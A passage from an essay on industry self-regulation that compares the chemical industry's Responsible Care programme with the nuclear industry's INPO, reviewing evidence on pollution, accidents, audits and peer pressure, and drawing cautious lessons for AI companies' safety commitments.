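Another possible explanation is that members reported their releases more fully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox also found that their models explained only a small part of the differences in improvement between companies.

The chemical industry's total releases, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. Members of Responsible Care could therefore truthfully advertise a large reduction, and the programme would have looked like a success without non-members for comparison. But the speed-up after 1990 came from companies outside the programme, while members improved no faster than before. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

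### Fewer accidents

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) confirmed the result on pollution in a draft paper, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. They found that members' plants released more pollution than non-members' plants throughout 1995–2010, although releases fell in both groups.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. In their slides on the research, they count only accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

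Companies that join a safety programme may differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison could mislead. To get around this, the two economists used pressure from pollution regulators, which makes a company more likely to join Responsible Care but, they assumed, doesn't itself change how often its plants have accidents. If managers under that pressure also became more careful about explosions, the estimate would be too high. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Even the lower figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

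A likely reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is who is harmed. An explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while routine releases mostly harm the neighbours. Companies already wanted fewer explosions, and a programme that spread good practice could help them. They had much less reason to spend money on cutting pollution unless someone made them.

### Auditors from 2005

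The chemical industry resisted King and Lenox's findings at first, then acted on them. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King recalls that the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside checks and designed a system for disciplining companies that didn't comply. Certification by independent auditors became compulsory in 2005. Members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

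King thought the early signs were good because members had become more likely to use environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. The studies that followed plants until 2010 are less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the published version of the draft, compared 821 plants before and after the change. They subtracted the change in emissions at non-members' plants from the change at members' plants over the same period, to cancel out anything that affected both groups, such as a new law or a recession. They found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a similar method on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

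Certification may have had an effect too small to distinguish from noise in these results, but there are good reasons to expect little from it. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, so a plant with high emissions could pass. According to the 2013 draft, government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for a voluntary programme to add. The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire by the end of 2026 could also achieve little if they check only that procedures exist.

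### How INPO inspects a reactor

After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979, the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how appalling safety practices were before the accident and how INPO helped change them. The "hostages" are the utilities, because a serious accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them.

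US nuclear operators are also financially exposed to each other's accidents. Each site carries up to $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all US commercial reactors share the excess by paying deferred premiums, according to American Nuclear Insurers.

INPO has about 375 staff, including people on loan from the industry, and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. It describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. The system works roughly like this:

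1. INPO writes standards with the industry's help that go beyond what the law requires.
2. Plants send it performance data every month and report events, the most urgent within six working days. If INPO then issues one of its two highest levels of warning, every member must act on the recommendations.
3. About every two years, a team visits each plant. A full review has traditionally involved 18 to 25 specialists, including people from other utilities, who watch the operators handle simulated emergencies.
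4. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive the results in person.
5. Weak plants get closer monitoring and, if necessary, a recovery plan.

Chief executives must also attend a meeting where they discuss INPO's plant evaluations with each other, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was happening at his two reactors but knew less about what was happening at two of his coal-fired units. When utilities have not complied, INPO has taken the matter to their chief executives, their boards of directors, or its own board, which consists mainly of other utilities' chief executives.

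INPO keeps the details of each plant's evaluation private, which may make the inspectors franker and the utilities more willing to let them in. But outsiders have to take the scores on trust, whereas anyone can look up what a chemical plant releases.

Insurers and the NRC support the system from outside. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The NRC can shut a plant down, and King and Lenox quote Rees's description of it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They write that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

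### Evidence that it worked

US nuclear plants cut unplanned automatic shutdowns by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995, according to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). These shutdowns are a useful warning sign because each one means something went wrong. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that just under 70% of the plants INPO monitors, including some abroad, were in its category of least concern. INPO's target is 90% by 2030.

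The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and that it made today's level of safety possible. Nieh previously worked at INPO on loan from a utility, according to Nuclear News, so he knows the system well but is not a neutral witness.

It is difficult to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. Plants also installed better equipment and trained their staff more, while the regulator was responding to the same accident. PNNL, a US national laboratory, credits INPO with part of the improvement. Most of the figures come from the industry itself. The case for INPO therefore rests on expert opinion and a plausible account of how it works, rather than on a statistical comparison like the one that supports the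 case against the early Responsible Care.

Safety was also unusually profitable in the nuclear industry. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple automatic shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a plant that runs smoothly earns more. Research at MIT in 1998 modelled INPO's effects and found that even work meant to improve safety led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

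### What the chemical programme lacked

The differences between the programmes are easiest to see side by side:

| | Responsible Care before certification | Responsible Care with certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself; voluntary peer review from 1996 | Independent auditors | INPO staff and specialists from other utilities |
| What they check | Progress in adopting the codes | Whether management systems exist and work | How well people run the plant, with a score |
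| How often | Every year | Every three years | About every two years, with monitoring in between |
| Pressure on a company that fails | Gentle persuasion; no expulsions by 2000 | Loss of certification and a disciplinary procedure | Other chief executives, insurers and the NRC |
| Shared cost of one company's failure | Damaged reputation | Damaged reputation | Damaged reputation and a share of the accident bill |

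King's later summary of the research puts the ability to punish companies first among the conditions for an effective programme, followed by clear and impartial checks. The chemical industry eventually adopted such checks, but they examined companies' systems rather than their results, and the penalties remained much weaker than a regulator's power to close a plant. Whatever its design, a private programme may also be unable to do much about harms that its members don't pay for.

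Research on a wider range of industries supports the view that regulators matter. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used a sample of US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to study when a plant's commitment to police itself led to better compliance with the law. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if the plants had committed without an explicit threat of penalties. A plausible explanation for the effect of threats is that a company under direct threat may promise whatever makes the threat go away.

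Short and Toffel also found that plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to do what they had promised, so self-regulation worked worst at the plants where it would have been most useful. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace state enforcement. The result may not fully apply to promises about AI, because these plants promised to obey existing law, whereas AI companies have mostly promised things that no law required.

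### Customers who could not leave

INPO is an attractive model for AI, but its members faced much less competition than AI companies do. For most of INPO's history, US utilities were local monopolies. Households could not switch electricity companies, so a utility that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to a careless one. King and Lenox mention this lack of competition as one reason INPO may have succeeded.

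The utilities' customers couldn't switch, as in one version of the earlier two-company example, so skipping safety work would have cost a utility more than it saved. INPO helped the utilities do something that was already in their interest. It is much less certain that peer pressure could make AI developers act against their own interest.

Competition has since reached parts of the electricity market, and INPO says its members still share their safety experience, though not power market data. This is mildly encouraging, but it is INPO's own account, and two utilities selling the same electricity have few reactor secrets to protect. Rivals can use an AI developer's safety evidence to learn how it makes progress, which is why Anthropic removed so much of it from METR's report.

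Nuclear engineers agree on many warning signs of an accident and can count them, and regulators can weigh a chemical release in pounds, but there is no agreed unit for how close an AI model came to causing a catastrophe. A stolen model can also run anywhere, while a reactor stays in one place. AI developers are somewhat exposed to each other's failures, since the attack on Hugging Face brought pressure on companies that had nothing to do with it. But they don't have to pay for a rival's accident, and no US agency can inspect them and order them to stop, as the NRC can with a reactor.

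INPO now has to deal with companies that look more like AI developers. Dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. By April 2026, eleven reactor vendors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers, but only one of them was among the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, according to Camacho. The start-ups want to protect their designs, and INPO has been signing confidentiality agreements with some of them so that they can talk. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that businesses will question anything that doesn't contribute directly to their profits.

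Some of the newcomers may still join INPO. Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, said it hoped to do so as early as 2026. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. The NRC plans to inspect power plants less, and Nieh has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. INPO built much of that culture when it had a strict regulator behind it and every operator as a member. The NRC may be relaxing its oversight just as the industry gains companies that have accepted neither INPO's inspections nor the need for them.
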